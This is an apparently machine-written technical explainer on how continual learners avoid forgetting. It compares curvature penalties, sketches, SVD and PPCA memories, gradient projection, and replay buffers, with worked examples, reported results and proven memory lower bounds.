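1. After each task, build a new sketch with as many rows as the stored one, using fresh random groups and signs.
2. Multiply the new sketch by √c and the stored one by √(1 − c), where c is a number between 0 and 1.
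3. Add the two row by row and store only the sum.
4. During the next task, use this sum in the penalty and measure movement from the latest weights.

The square roots are needed because the penalty squares each row. They give the new task a share c of the penalty and the older tasks a share 1 − c. Squaring also produces cross terms, but the random signs cancel these on average, as they do within a single sketch.

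A constant c makes the old tasks fade quickly. Li and colleagues used c = 0.5 in their synthetic experiment, which would leave the first task with a share of 1/512 after ten tasks. The learner can instead give all tasks equal shares by setting c = 1/t at task t, and then multiply the penalty by t to approximate the running sum that joint training requires.

Li and colleagues also prove that the merged penalty stays close to the exact one for every move at once, but only if the number of rows grows with the square of the number of tasks. Ten tasks need 100 times as many rows as one. The requirement is this strict because the permitted error stays the same while the total penalty grows, but the theorem still doesn't cover a fixed-size sketch over an open-ended sequence. The evidence for a fixed size comes from experiments, in which, for example, 50-row sketches beat diagonals on ten permuted-MNIST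 tasks.

### Truncated singular value decomposition

The merge by hand works in the same way on a larger scale:

1. Multiply each retained direction by the square root of its weight.
2. Place these vectors side by side with the new task's feature vectors, or with its gradients in a neural network.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of this table, which replaces its columns with perpendicular directions ranked by size.
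4. Keep the top k directions, with the squares of their singular values as weights, and delete everything else.

The k directions kept at each merge approximate the full matrix at least as well as any other k would, but the result can still be poor after many merges. Suppose a learner has room for one direction. Task 1 has curvature 1 along direction A, and tasks 2 to 10 each have curvature 0.6 along a perpendicular direction B. At every merge, the learner keeps A and drops B because 0.6 is less than 1, even though B's curvature totals 5.4 across the nine tasks. If task 1 had come last, the learner would have kept B.

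*SketchOGD* (Min, Wright and colleagues, 2023) points out this same dependence on the order of the data in incremental principal component analysis, which is closely related to this procedure. An equally weighted sum of sketches avoids the problem because the order of addition doesn't matter.

### How large an exact memory has to be

Khan and Swaroop (2021), in *Knowledge-Adaptation Priors*, work out how many vectors a learner needs to lose nothing. Let Φ be the matrix whose columns are the feature vectors φ_i of all old examples. Its singular value decomposition is a sum of terms s_j u_j v_jᵀ, where u_j is a direction in weight space and v_j has one entry per example. The number of terms is the rank of Φ, which can't exceed the number of features.

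In linear regression, the exact penalty for moving from the old weights w_t to w is

Σ_i (φ_i · (w − w_t))² = Σ_j s_j² (u_j · (w − w_t))².

The left side has one term per example, and the right side has one per direction. A thousand copies of the same input therefore need only one vector, with a thousand times the weight, and a million examples with 200 features need at most 200 vectors. *Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression*, by Yohan Jung and colleagues, gives each vector's weight as s_j, but the proof requires s_j².

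Logistic regression predicts a probability p(φ · w), where p(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). The gradient of the old loss is still a combination of the vectors u_j, so the same number of vectors can reproduce it. But Khan and Swaroop's formula for the weight on u_j is now

s_j (v_j · D) / [p(u_j · w) − p(u_j · w_t)],

where D lists how much the predicted probability has changed for each old example. In linear regression p(f) is simply f, so everything that depends on w cancels and leaves s_j². In logistic regression it doesn't cancel. The correct weight changes as the model trains, and calculating it takes all the old data.

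A model with one parameter, w, shows how much this matters. Suppose w is 0 after task 1 and the old inputs are 1 and 3. The rank is 1, so the memory is the single vector u = 1. For tiny moves from w = 0, the correct weight on u is 1² + 3² = 10. For a move to w = 2, it is about 4.9, because the probability for input 3 is already close to 1 and can hardly change. No fixed weight is correct for both moves. Storing both inputs would be exact for every move but would take two vectors, twice the rank.

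### Fitting the memory to old and new data together

Jung and colleagues settle for a memory that has the right curvature at the newest weights. Their method is called Hessian matching, after the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes curvature. For yes-or-no labels, it works as follows:

1. Train on the new task with a penalty that treats each stored vector as an old example and compares the new model's prediction for it with the old model's.
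2. At the resulting weights, calculate p(1 − p) for every new example and every stored vector. This is the curvature of the logistic loss, which is 0.25 for an undecided prediction and about 0.01 for one that is 99 per cent certain.
3. Multiply each new feature vector by the square root of its p(1 − p), and each stored vector by the square root of its weight times p(1 − p). Put all of them into one table.
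4. Find K vectors such that each column of the table is close to a random mixture of them, plus noise of variance ε. This model is probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA).
5. Split each fitted vector into a direction of length 1 and a weight, divide the weight by p(1 − p) for that direction, and delete the task's data.

The fit aims to satisfy

new memory's curvature + εI = new task's curvature + old memory's curvature.

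The fitting algorithm alternates between estimating the mixtures and improving the vectors. In linear regression, step 2 is unnecessary because the curvature is the same at all weights. The match then holds everywhere if K is at least the rank.

The term εI could recover some of what truncation loses. In the merge worked by hand, setting ε = 0.2 and lowering the two retained weights to 0.8 and 0.6 reproduces the full penalty. In a larger model, the dropped directions have different weights, and a single ε can't match them all. PPCA can estimate ε from the data, but Jung and colleagues fix it at a small constant for simplicity.

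With more than two classes, they match the curvature summed over the classes and ignore interactions between classes, which adds another approximation.

Comparing predictions avoids relying on the values of p(1 − p) from the old weights, which a quadratic penalty keeps using and which Khan and Swaroop call stale. In one of their tests, a logistic model separating odd from even digits had to learn the nines after training on all the other digits. The quadratic penalty did poorly even with the full curvature matrix, while the penalty on predictions performed almost as well as joint training. Neural networks are harder because their features change during training. On CIFAR-10, Khan and Swaroop found that comparing predictions did clearly worse than joint training even with half of the old data in memory, although softening the predicted probabilities narrowed the gap.

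### How well the fitted memories work

Jung and colleagues ran their largest test on Split-ImageNet, which divides 1.28 million photographs into ten tasks of 100 classes each. They trained only a logistic-regression layer on top of a frozen, pretrained image network. With a memory equal to 0.3 per cent of the data, the fitted vectors gave 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 30 per cent for replay, which mixes stored examples into training. With a memory equal to 2 per cent of the data, the fitted vectors gave 74 per cent, close to the 77.6 per cent from training on all the tasks at once.

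The memory is less compact than these percentages make it seem. If they refer to the whole training set, the two memories contain about 3,800 and 25,600 vectors. If they refer to a single task's images, 2 per cent is still about 2,560 vectors. The image network produces only 768 features, so the rank is at most 768. Approaching joint training therefore took several times as many vectors as the rank, as the example with inputs 1 and 3 would lead us to expect.

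A classifier trained with squared error on the same features could store its exact covariance matrix in about 295,000 numbers, a tenth of the smaller memory, and match the result of training it on all tasks together. Jung and colleagues don't report that comparison. They also chose the examples for their replay baseline at random, so better-chosen examples might narrow the gap.

The advantage was much smaller on five permuted-MNIST tasks. With a memory of 1 per cent, the fitted vectors gave 52.2 per cent accuracy and replay gave 49.0. With 10 per cent, replay was slightly more accurate, at 62.3 per cent against 61.3 for the fitted vectors.

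On a sequence of five odd-or-even digit tasks, changing ε by a factor of 100 changed average accuracy by at most about two percentage points. With the smallest memory, average accuracy was 84 per cent, but accuracy on the third task was only 62 per cent.

A linear-regression test compared PPCA with the truncated decomposition on MNIST digits, taken two at a time. Joint training reached about 84 per cent accuracy. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

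| Vectors added per task | Average, truncated | Average, PPCA | First task, truncated / PPCA | Last task, truncated / PPCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.9 | 69.7 | 77.6 / 92.0 | 90.5 / 87.4 |
| 40 | 74.5 | 79.8 | 87.7 / 95.9 | 88.9 / 81.6 |
| 160 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 89.5 / 96.6 | 88.6 / 78.5 |
| 320 | 82.8 | 81.5 | 90.1 / 96.5 | 88.7 / 77.3 |

Jung and colleagues attribute PPCA's advantage at small memory sizes to its numerical robustness. But at every memory size, PPCA did better on the first task and worse on the last, which a stronger penalty would also cause. Tuning the penalty strength separately for each method would show which explanation is right.

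The memory grew with every task, both in this test and in a toy problem with 21 features where the learner closely matched joint training. So neither result shows that a fixed-size memory is enough for a long sequence of tasks.

### Forbidding movement instead of penalising it

Projection methods forbid movement along stored directions altogether. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, introduced a simple version:

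1. After each task, compute the gradient of the network's output for the correct class on a sample of examples.
2. Subtract the part of each gradient that lies along directions already in memory, and store the rest as a new direction.
3. During later tasks, subtract from every update the part that lies along any stored direction.

A small step along the remaining update leaves the old outputs almost unchanged. It also reduces the new task's loss, unless the remaining update is zero.

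In linear regression, projection is equivalent to an infinite penalty on the stored directions. Letting γ_j go to infinity in the earlier formula gives an excess risk of (σ²/n)(1 + h_j/g_j) for direction j. Freezing a direction therefore adds (σ²/n)(h_j/g_j), while leaving it unprotected adds (σ²/n)(g_j/h_j). Freezing adds little risk when the first task has much better data on a direction than the second, and a lot in the opposite case. It also leaves the first task's noise in the weight permanently, whereas the running sum averages that noise out over later tasks.

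Farajtabar and colleagues tested gradient projection on five permuted-MNIST tasks. After the last task, accuracy on the first was 79.5 per cent, compared with 64.5 for elastic weight consolidation, 60.6 without protection against forgetting and 93.2 for joint training. A method that stored images instead of gradients reached 85.5. Both methods had room for 200 items, but each gradient contained about 90,000 numbers and each image only 784, so projection used more than 100 times as much memory.

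Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, greatly reduced the memory needed. The gradient for a layer's weights is always built from its inputs, so they store directions among the inputs, which takes 784 numbers per direction in the first layer. They keep the fewest directions that account for a set share of the inputs' squared size, usually 95 to 99 per cent. For later tasks, they add directions only for the part of the inputs that the memory doesn't yet cover. On ten permuted-MNIST tasks, this used about 400 times less memory than storing gradients and raised average accuracy from 82.6 to 93.9 per cent. *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (2026) still uses the approach, with a 99 per cent threshold, in models that combine images and text.

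The protection is exact only under ideal conditions. *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama, 2020) proves that projection is robust to forgetting in the neural tangent kernel regime. In ordinary networks, the gradients change during training and the stored ones go out of date, so Farajtabar and colleagues needed a low learning rate. *PLATE* (2026) adds that if the permitted directions affect the old outputs at all, a small step in at least one of them increases the old task's loss.

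### Running out of free directions

Projection blocks all further learning once the protected directions fill the weight space. If a model has 200 weights and each task adds 10 new perpendicular directions, 100 directions remain free after 10 tasks and none remain after 20, so the projection reduces every update for task 21 to zero. A learner with a finite penalty could still adapt. Where the old and new curvature are equal, it would move halfway from the old estimate to the new task's estimate.

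If each task after the first added only 2 new directions and shared the other 8 with earlier tasks, the 200 available directions would last for 96 tasks. Running out does harm when label noise makes the first estimates inaccurate or when tasks need different weights. If the labels had no noise and one weight vector suited every task, it would do no harm, because 200 independent directions already determine all 200 weights.

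Saha and colleagues used up 78 per cent of the available space on five dissimilar image datasets. At that rate, the seventh task would exhaust it, and they acknowledge that no new learning is possible after that.

One precaution is to plan the memory's capacity in advance, which requires a good estimate of how many tasks will come. *Expandable and Differentiable Dual Memories with Orthogonal Regularization for Exemplar-free Continual Learning* (2025) stores vectors of 256 numbers each and freezes some of them after every task. It caps the total at about 1,700 vectors so that no more than 256 are ever frozen.

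Projection also requires more storage and more computation at each step as the number of stored directions grows, and *FOGO* (2026) describes both as prohibitive for large models. Min and colleagues keep storage constant with a table of k columns. They multiply each old gradient by k random numbers, one per column, and add each result to its column. Before each new task, they convert the columns into perpendicular directions and prevent updates along them.

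When k is well below the number of weights, the learner always has free directions left, but it forgets along the old gradient directions that are missing from the table. Min and colleagues measure what is missing as the total squared length of the parts of the old gradients that lie outside the retained directions. For k = 50, their bound implies that the expected total is at most about twice what it would be with the best 25 directions.

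Even with plenty of free directions, projection can block useful learning. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) notes that projection struggles when the tasks' inputs overlap substantially, because much of what the new task needs lies in forbidden directions. Shang, Shao and colleagues, in *Divide and Orthogonalize*, therefore measure how much of the new task's gradient lies along an old task's directions. They remove that part only when its share is small, and otherwise treat the tasks as related and let the new one build on the old. *Learning in the Null Space* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to scale down updates along stored directions instead of removing them. This makes projection more like a finite penalty.

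## Storing old examples instead of directions

A learner that uses replay doesn't summarise the old task's curvature. It keeps a replay buffer of m old examples and mixes them into the training data for every new task. In the two-task protocol, it minimises

(average squared error on task 2's examples) + (average squared error on the m stored examples).

If the learner replaces the stored labels with the predictions of w₁, the second term becomes (w − w₁)ᵀĜ(w − w₁), where Ĝ is the average of xxᵀ over the stored inputs. This is also a quadratic penalty, with an importance matrix built from m vectors. A penalty with k retained directions has the same form, but the learner builds it by computing the most important directions rather than using whichever examples it drew.

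### Random examples and chosen directions

Suppose task 1 has one-hot inputs, with the 1 in position 1 with probability 1/2, position 2 with probability 1/4, position 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. These probabilities are the eigenvalues. Ten chosen directions cover the first ten positions and leave out eigenvalues that add up to 0.001. Of ten random examples, about five have the 1 in position 1, and the positions that never appear have eigenvalues that add up to 0.13 on average. In both cases, the sum of the missing eigenvalues limits the noise that task 2 can add to task 1, so the limit is more than a hundred times higher with the random examples. It takes about 1,500 random examples to match the ten directions.

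Nearly all the damage comes from positions the buffer misses. When the buffer covers a position, its weight in Ĝ is often wrong, but by the fixed-design formula, a penalty of half or twice the right size adds at most an eighth to the error of joint training along that direction. Random examples also do better when the important directions matter equally. Covering ten equally likely positions takes 29 random examples on average.

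Chosen directions are therefore the better use of memory in a linear model, where a direction takes up as much memory as an example. In the network with a million weights, however, a direction takes up as much as 325 small images. If that network's curvature had the eigenvalues above, 1,500 images would protect the old task as well as ten directions, using less than half the memory.

### Old labels or old predictions

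Storing old examples with their original labels wastes information in linear regression. For a single weight with g = 1, h = 0.001, n = 1,000 and σ² = 1, a buffer of ten typical examples with their original labels contains ten noisy observations of the weight, and the excess risk is about 0.1. Using the predictions of w₁ as labels reduces the excess risk to about 0.001, because w₁ averages the noise of all 1,000 labels. The learner can record these predictions in place of the original labels before it starts task 2, so they take no extra memory.

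The difference seems smaller in neural networks. In the language-modelling test in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), replay that matched the old model's predicted probabilities led to the least forgetting, but ordinary training on the replayed text was only slightly worse.

The share of old examples in each training batch can be set separately from the size of the buffer, since even ten stored examples can be repeated any number of times. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) studies models that learn to match the distribution of their training data. If all the data is new, the best-fitting model gives old outputs no weight, even though it is capable of representing them. Only old samples in the training data change this. If they make up a tenth of the data, old outputs get a tenth of the weight. The size of the buffer then determines how accurately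 the samples represent the old task.

### What theory says about buffer size

*The Ideal Continual Learner* gives a guarantee for replay with s random examples from each old task. It assumes that one weight vector minimises the expected loss of every task, that the weights are bounded, and that the loss can't change too steeply as the weights move. The learner must also find the exact minimum of its training loss. With probability 1 − δ, each old task then adds an error of at most the order of

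√(d · ln s · ln(dT/δ) / s).

The bound falls as the buffer grows, which is relevant to an old dispute about whether replay only makes a model overfit its buffer. But the bound is far too loose to help choose s. For two tasks and 200 weights, with δ = 0.05 and all unknown constants set to 1, lowering the bound on the error to 0.1 takes about 2.7 million stored examples.

The bound is the same for any random selection. *The Ideal Continual Learner* contrasts this with the popularity of methods that pick representative examples, and cites reports that such methods don't necessarily beat random choice. Selection can still matter a great deal, since in the one-hot case ten well-chosen examples can replace 1,500 random ones.

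Peng and colleagues prove a stronger result in their 2026 paper on recovery guarantees. They assume that one true function generates every task's labels, up to noise, and that each task's inputs are a fixed transformation of earlier ones, such as a rotation. Once the buffer is large enough, their bound on the average error is proportional to d/(Ts), so it shrinks with more tasks. If the learner instead divides a fixed total buffer among the tasks, Ts stays roughly constant and so does the bound.

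That holds only while each task keeps more than about κ²(d ln T + ln(1/δ)) examples in memory, where κ² is 3 for a linear model with Gaussian inputs. With 200 weights, ten tasks and δ = 0.05, this is about 1,400 examples per task if we ignore constants and smaller logarithms. Storing the examples from the nine old tasks then takes about 2.5 million numbers, compared with 20,300 for a learner that keeps the running sum of covariance matrices. For a million weights, the formula gives about seven million examples per task. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave models with more weights than stored examples to future work.

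Other bounds use the amount of information the trained weights contain about the data instead of the number of weights. In *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning*, Wen, Gong and colleagues (2025) bound the gap between the training loss and the expected loss over all tasks. Their bound is proportional to √(I/(m + n)), where I is the mutual information between the final weights and the training data. They assume that the stored examples are a random sample and that the losses rarely take extreme values. The formula can't give a buffer size before training, because I depends on the training run.

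They also prove that this bound is tightest for a buffer of one example, and take this as support for small buffers. That doesn't follow, because the gap can be small even when the loss on old tasks is high, if the training loss is high too. Their argument also assumes that the training loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss over all tasks. With one stored example and 1,000 new ones, the old tasks make up about a thousandth of the training loss, no matter how much they count in the final score.

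Gong, Zhang and colleagues (August 2026), in *Drift and Dependence*, avoid this imbalance by giving each old task its own average in the training loss. Their bound allows the tasks to differ in any way and separates two sources of error at each layer of a network. The first, drift, occurs because the network fits its features to the particular examples in the buffer, so those examples stop being typical of the old task once they pass through the network. Drift is zero at the input and grows with depth. The second, dependence, builds up as the learner trains repeatedly on the same few examples. Gong and colleagues offer these quantities as diagnostics and don't claim a tighter bound, so their theory doesn't produce a buffer size either.

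*Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) goes beyond linear regression but assumes an unlimited buffer, so it doesn't establish how many examples to store. For a neural network, that number has to come from experiments.

### Measured buffer curves

Dipu, Shamil and Chowdhury (2026), in *Neural Succession*, measured how forgetting falls as the buffer grows. They split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on all 20 ordered pairs of tasks. For each pair, they tried buffer sizes from 0 to 1,000 images in steps of 25 and recorded the smallest that kept forgetting below 10 per cent of the original accuracy on the first task.

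Without replay, accuracy on the first task fell by 29 percentage points on average. All 20 pairs met the criterion with at most 325 images, and the median was 100. A task has 10,000 training images, so the median buffer held 1 per cent of them. Because the network has about 11 million weights, even 325 images take up less than a tenth of the space of one retained direction.

These results are encouraging, but the test was easy. Each sequence had only two tasks, and the network had a separate output layer for each, so it never had to tell old classes from new ones. The criterion is also lenient, because it allows accuracy to fall from 95 per cent to about 86, when guessing gives 50. Dipu and colleagues' measure of task compatibility predicted forgetting without replay fairly well, but it could not predict the required buffer size, so each learner would need its own measurement of how forgetting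 changes with buffer size.

In a separate comparison on the full sequence of five tasks, average accuracy was 53.6 per cent without protection against forgetting and 52.6 per cent with elastic weight consolidation. Accuracy was 85.1 per cent with DER++, a replay method that stores the old network's outputs along with the examples.

Vander Eeckt and Van hamme (2026), in *Efficient Rehearsal for Continual Learning in ASR via Singular Value Tuning*, got by with far smaller buffers in speech recognition. Their method works as follows:

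1. Train the whole network on the new task without any protection.
2. Use the singular value decomposition to split the change in each layer's weight matrix into rank-one pieces.
3. Give each piece a gate between 0 and 1, starting near 0, so that the network begins close to its old weights.
4. Train only the gates, on the new data and the buffer together.

In the networks for the first two tests below, this leaves about 44,000 numbers to train instead of 42 million, so training on a few examples is less likely to cause overfitting. Most gates end up close to fully open or fully closed. The table gives the percentage of words transcribed wrongly, averaged over all tasks at the end of each sequence.

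| Method | English accents | Microphones and accents | Five languages | New Dutch speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 15.1 | 12.4 | 29.3 | 18.8 |
| Averaging old and new weights, no buffer | 13.7 | 9.0 | 23.2 | 17.4 |
| Replay, 1 utterance per task | 14.8 | 9.4 | – | – |
| Replay, 20 utterances in total | 14.6 | 7.8 | 26.0 | 17.4 |
| Replay, 200 utterances in total | 14.5 | 6.4 | 23.0 | 16.7 |
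| Gates, 1 utterance per task | 13.3 | 7.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gates, 20 utterances in total | 13.2 | 7.7 | 22.9 | 16.7 |
| Separate model for each task | 12.2 | 5.2 | 17.9 | 16.2 |

With 20 utterances, the gates did at least as well as ordinary replay with 200 in three of the four tests. Ordinary replay was clearly better in the second test. Its recordings are longer and vary less in speakers and vocabulary, so 200 of them represent the old tasks better than 200 short clips do in the accent test.

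The stored utterances account for only part of the gates' improvement. Averaging the old and new weights, which needs no examples, achieved roughly two-thirds or more of that improvement in every test. On the five languages, Vander Eeckt and Van hamme found no significant difference between averaging and the gates with 20 utterances. Much of the benefit probably comes from limiting how far the weights move.

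A small buffer can also fail when later training is harsh. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) tested a small amount of replay on a reasoning adapter, a set of extra weights trained on repeated solutions. When later training used only answers, without the reasoning, the adapter lost 72.9 points without replay and 39.6 with it. In another stress test, the same amount of replay reduced the loss to just above 3 points, the paper's limit for successful prevention.

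An average over old tasks can hide which ones are still being forgotten. *Replay on Demand* (2026) examined language models that continue pretraining on a new domain. A fixed replay mixture reduced forgetting overall, but the kinds of old text that were forgotten most without replay were generally still forgotten most with it. Concentrating replay on those kinds protected them better. A learner with a small buffer should therefore measure performance on each old task separately and give more space to those where it is falling.

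### How replay can increase forgetting

Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* that storing a few examples can cause more forgetting than storing none. This can happen even when the labels have no noise and one weight vector solves every task. In the setting they study, the model has more weights than a single task can determine, and the learner moves to the nearest weights that fit its current data.

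Three examples show the mechanism. Let task 1 contain x₁ = (1, 0, 0) and x₂ = (2, 2, 1)/3, both with label 0, and let task 2 contain x₃ = (0, 1, 0) with label 1.5. The weights (0, 1.5, −3) fit both tasks. The learner starts with all weights at zero, which already fits task 1.

Without replay, the learner moves to weights (0, 1.5, 0). The prediction for x₁ is still correct, but the prediction for x₂ is now 1, so the total squared error on task 1 is 1. If the learner replays x₂, it has to bring that prediction back to 0 while still fitting x₃. The nearest weights that do both are (−1.2, 1.5, −0.6). This removes the error on x₂ but changes a weight that the prediction for x₁, which was not stored, depends on. The prediction for x₁ is now −1.2, and the total squared error rises to 1.44.

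| What the learner stores from task 1 | Squared error on task 1 after task 2 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| x₁ | 1 |
| x₂ | 1.44 |
| The direction with the largest eigenvalue | 0.67 |
| Both examples | 0 |

A buffer with one randomly chosen example has an average error of 1.22, which is higher than with no buffer. The best single direction uses the same amount of memory and reduces the error by a third, because it combines both examples.

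Replay can do much more damage over a long sequence of tasks. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues construct a sequence in which x₁ appears in every task but the last and x₂ appears in only one. Without replay, average forgetting falls towards zero as the number of tasks grows. Replaying x₂ during the last task keeps average forgetting above a positive constant, because the error moves to x₁, which nearly every task contains.

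They also prove that, for some pairs of tasks, replaying m random examples increases forgetting on average, not just when the choice of examples is unlucky. This can happen even when m is a sizeable fraction of the number of weights. Each task leaves some directions in weight space undetermined, and forgetting depends on the angle between task 1's free directions and task 2's. Forgetting is small when the angle is near 0 or 90 degrees and largest when it is around 45. Replay removes some of task 2's free directions, which can widen a small angle towards 45 degrees. In the example above, replaying x₂ widens the angle from 27 to 37 degrees. If the smallest angle is at least 45 degrees, replay can't increase forgetting on average over random true weights.

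Mahdaviyeh and colleagues found similar behaviour in neural networks. They also found a simple sequence of digit tasks in which replay increased forgetting. The risk is greatest when the buffer covers only part of what the old task needs. Error on the buffer can't be used to detect this forgetting, since it was zero in the harmful case, so the learner should measure forgetting on old examples it doesn't replay.

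The timing of replay may also help. *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (Deng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual mixed replay with revisiting old data in sequence. In the three-example case, training on x₃ first and then on x₂ leaves an error of 0.44 on each task. The total of 0.89 is lower than with mixed replay or no replay, although the new task is no longer fitted exactly.

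### Choosing between examples and directions

Privacy rules may determine whether a learner can store old examples. If it has to delete personal data, it can't keep the original recordings or messages. But stored directions can also expose personal data. In a linear model, the gradient from one example is a multiple of its input, so a stored gradient can reveal the input almost completely. Directions that combine many people's data reveal less about each person.

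A generative model can produce its own replay data, so no old examples need to be stored. *Forgetting in Language Models* tested this at a very small scale. A transformer with two million weights learned four tasks on three-digit numbers, such as addition and sorting, one after another, and replaying examples it had generated eliminated forgetting. However, a model that has memorised personal data may reproduce it in the examples it generates.

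If the rules allow either examples or directions to be stored, the choice depends partly on how many examples fit in the memory one direction takes. This is the number of weights divided by the size of a labelled example, or about 3,600 for the ResNet-18 and its small images, which strongly favours replay. A text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 integers, while a direction in a model with a billion weights takes a billion numbers. Directions are the better choice when the model is small and the inputs are large. One minute of raw audio at 16,000 samples a second takes as much memory as 96 directions in a model with 10,000 weights. An example and a direction are about the same size for a linear layer on frozen features, where vectors fitted to the curvature did much better than random replay on Split-ImageNet at the smallest memory size. Replay also adds computation to every training step, which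 may matter more than storage.

Stored examples have another advantage when a network's curvature changes during training, because the learner can compute their loss at any weights, not only near w₁. Even a small buffer may be more useful than an accurate matrix if the new task requires large weight changes or the network has to tell old classes from new ones.

Finally, the old labels may no longer be correct. If flat prices have doubled since task 1, replaying the old prices pulls the model towards them, and so does a penalty for moving away from w₁. With stored examples, the learner can relabel or delete the ones that are out of date. It can't do this with a sketch or a set of merged directions, because they combine the contributions of individual examples. If the labels are noisy but still valid, the old model's predictions are usually better targets than the original labels, unless the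 old model never learned the task well.

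## What no method can avoid: proven lower bounds on memory

The theorem about k + 1 directions applies only to low-rank penalties, and a single number γ was enough to avoid its limit. A limit that holds for every method has to be based on how many different pasts the learner must be able to tell apart. If any two of N pasts require different answers on the final test, the learner must end up in a different state after each one. This takes at least log₂ N bits of memory, whether the learner stores them as weights, penalties, sketches or examples.

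Suppose a learner is taught 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts in each of 100 tasks, then tested on all of them at the end. There are 2^100,000 possible combinations of answers, so a learner that answers everything correctly must store at least 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes. Allowing errors on 1 per cent of the facts lowers this minimum by only 8 per cent.

Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022) prove in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* that even when tasks share a rule, storing the rule and dropping the facts can also fail.

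### PAC learning and VC dimension

Their proof uses PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a standard framework for yes-or-no classification. Each data point takes b bits to write down. A *hypothesis* is a function that labels every point 0 or 1, and the learner is given a class of hypotheses, at least one of which labels every point correctly. The learner must, with high probability, return a function that mislabels at most a fraction ε of new points.

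The *VC dimension* v measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of points that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. For example, an interval on a line can label points inside it 1 and points outside it 0. Intervals can produce all four labellings of two points, but no interval can label the outer two of three points 1 and the middle one 0, so v = 2. A linear classifier with d weights and no constant term has v = d.

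Two standard facts connect v to memory. About v/ε examples are enough to learn one task to error ε, and storing one hypothesis takes at most on the order of v·b bits.

A *proper* learner must return a hypothesis from the class, while an *improper* learner may return any function. For example, a majority vote among the intervals 1–6, 1–2 and 5–6 gives label 1 to 1–2 and 5–6 but not to the gap between them. No single interval does this, so a learner that returns the vote is improper. Chen and colleagues count deep networks as improper, so a bound that covers only proper learners would have little bearing on them.

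In the continual version, T tasks arrive one after another, each with its own distribution of points, and a single hypothesis in the class labels every point in every task correctly. The learner may use unlimited examples, computation and working memory during each task. The bound applies only to the bits the learner carries from each task to the next. After the last task, the learner must reconstruct from those bits alone a final function with error at most ε on every task.

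### The bound for a single pass

Chen and colleagues prove that for any T and v, any ε up to 0.01, and data points that are long enough, some class with VC dimension of order v requires memory of order

T·v·b/ε bits.

A learner could reach this figure, up to logarithmic factors, by storing a training set of v/ε examples for every task, so for these classes no method scales better than keeping the data. The shared hypothesis takes up only about v·b bits. The memory required is larger by a factor of T/ε, which is 10,000 for 100 tasks and a permitted error of 1 per cent.

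The proof is easiest to follow when data points are short and ε is a fixed constant. The lower bound to prove is then T·v bits. The construction has T blocks of v cells each, and every cell contains the numbers from 1 to T·v. For example, ten tasks with v = 5 give 50 cells with 50 numbers each. Each hypothesis has one special block and assigns label 1 to every number outside it. Inside the block, it assigns label 1 to exactly one number in each cell and 0 to the rest.

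Three people share the problem:

1. Alice has the first T tasks. She holds one secret number for every cell, drawn at random. Task i consists of the secret numbers in block i, all with label 1.
2. Bob has the last task. It concerns one block, which Alice doesn't know. In each cell of that block, Bob holds half of the numbers, never including Alice's secret, all with label 0.
3. Charlie gets one test point from Bob's block and has to give its label. Half the time it is one of Alice's secrets, and otherwise it is one of Bob's numbers.

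One hypothesis fits everything. Its special block is Bob's, and the numbers it labels 1 are Alice's secrets in that block. Alice can train any continual learner on her tasks and send its memory to Bob, who trains it on the last task and sends the memory to Charlie. The messages are the learner's memory, so if the three can't succeed with short messages, no learner can succeed with a small memory.

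Alice's message has to cover T·v cells, so if it is much shorter than T·v bits, it contains almost no information about the cell Charlie will be asked about. Bob then can't tell which of the numbers missing from his half is Alice's secret. He can only help Charlie by describing which numbers are in his own half, and that takes about one bit for each of the T·v numbers in the cell. So at least one of the two messages must be of order T·v bits.

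Before the last task, every label is 1, so a learner that always answers 1 makes no errors. The problem is hard because the learner can tell which old examples mattered only when the last task arrives, and by then it no longer has them. A learner that has to choose which directions to retain faces the same difficulty.

### Why two people are not enough

Proofs of this type usually need only Alice and Bob, but here that would give a far weaker bound. Alice could send any hypothesis that fits her own tasks, which takes about v·b bits. Bob could then define a function that makes no errors on any task by using his own labels on the points in his task and Alice's hypothesis everywhere else.

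This function contains all of Bob's data, so a learner with a small memory couldn't hold it. Because Charlie has only Bob's message to work from, the size of the final function also counts.

### From the simple case to the full bound

The full theorem also needs the factors b and 1/ε. Using longer numbers doesn't produce the factor b, because the three could agree in advance to sort all numbers into 100 random groups. Alice would send only the group that contains her secret, and Charlie would answer 1 if the test point fell in that group. This takes seven bits per cell however long the numbers are, and it is wrong on only about 1 per cent of Bob's points. Chen and colleagues prevent this by replacing each secret number with a secret line on a grid of points. Charlie needs a number of bits proportional to b to recognise points on the line reliably.

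The factor 1/ε comes from packing about 1/(100ε) blocks into each task. A learner whose error on a task is at most ε can get at most 1 per cent of any block in it wrong.

A learner could solve the hard case by storing every secret line, which takes about T·v·b/(100ε) bits. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is 100 times the size of one hypothesis; without the 100 in the denominator, it would be 10,000 times. For the same values, the constants in the proof guarantee a minimum of less than 1 per cent of the size of one hypothesis. The theorem is therefore strong evidence about how memory has to grow with the number of tasks in the worst case, but it can't be used to reject a particular memory budget.

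### What several passes save

The bound assumes that the learner sees each task once. Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that goes through the whole sequence c times. It works for every hypothesis class and needs about

(T/ε)^(2/c) · v·b bits,

if we ignore logarithmic terms and powers of c. The table shows the first factor for T = 100 and ε = 0.01.

| Passes | Memory as a multiple of v·b |
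|---|---|
| 1 (a stored training set for every task) | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 100 |
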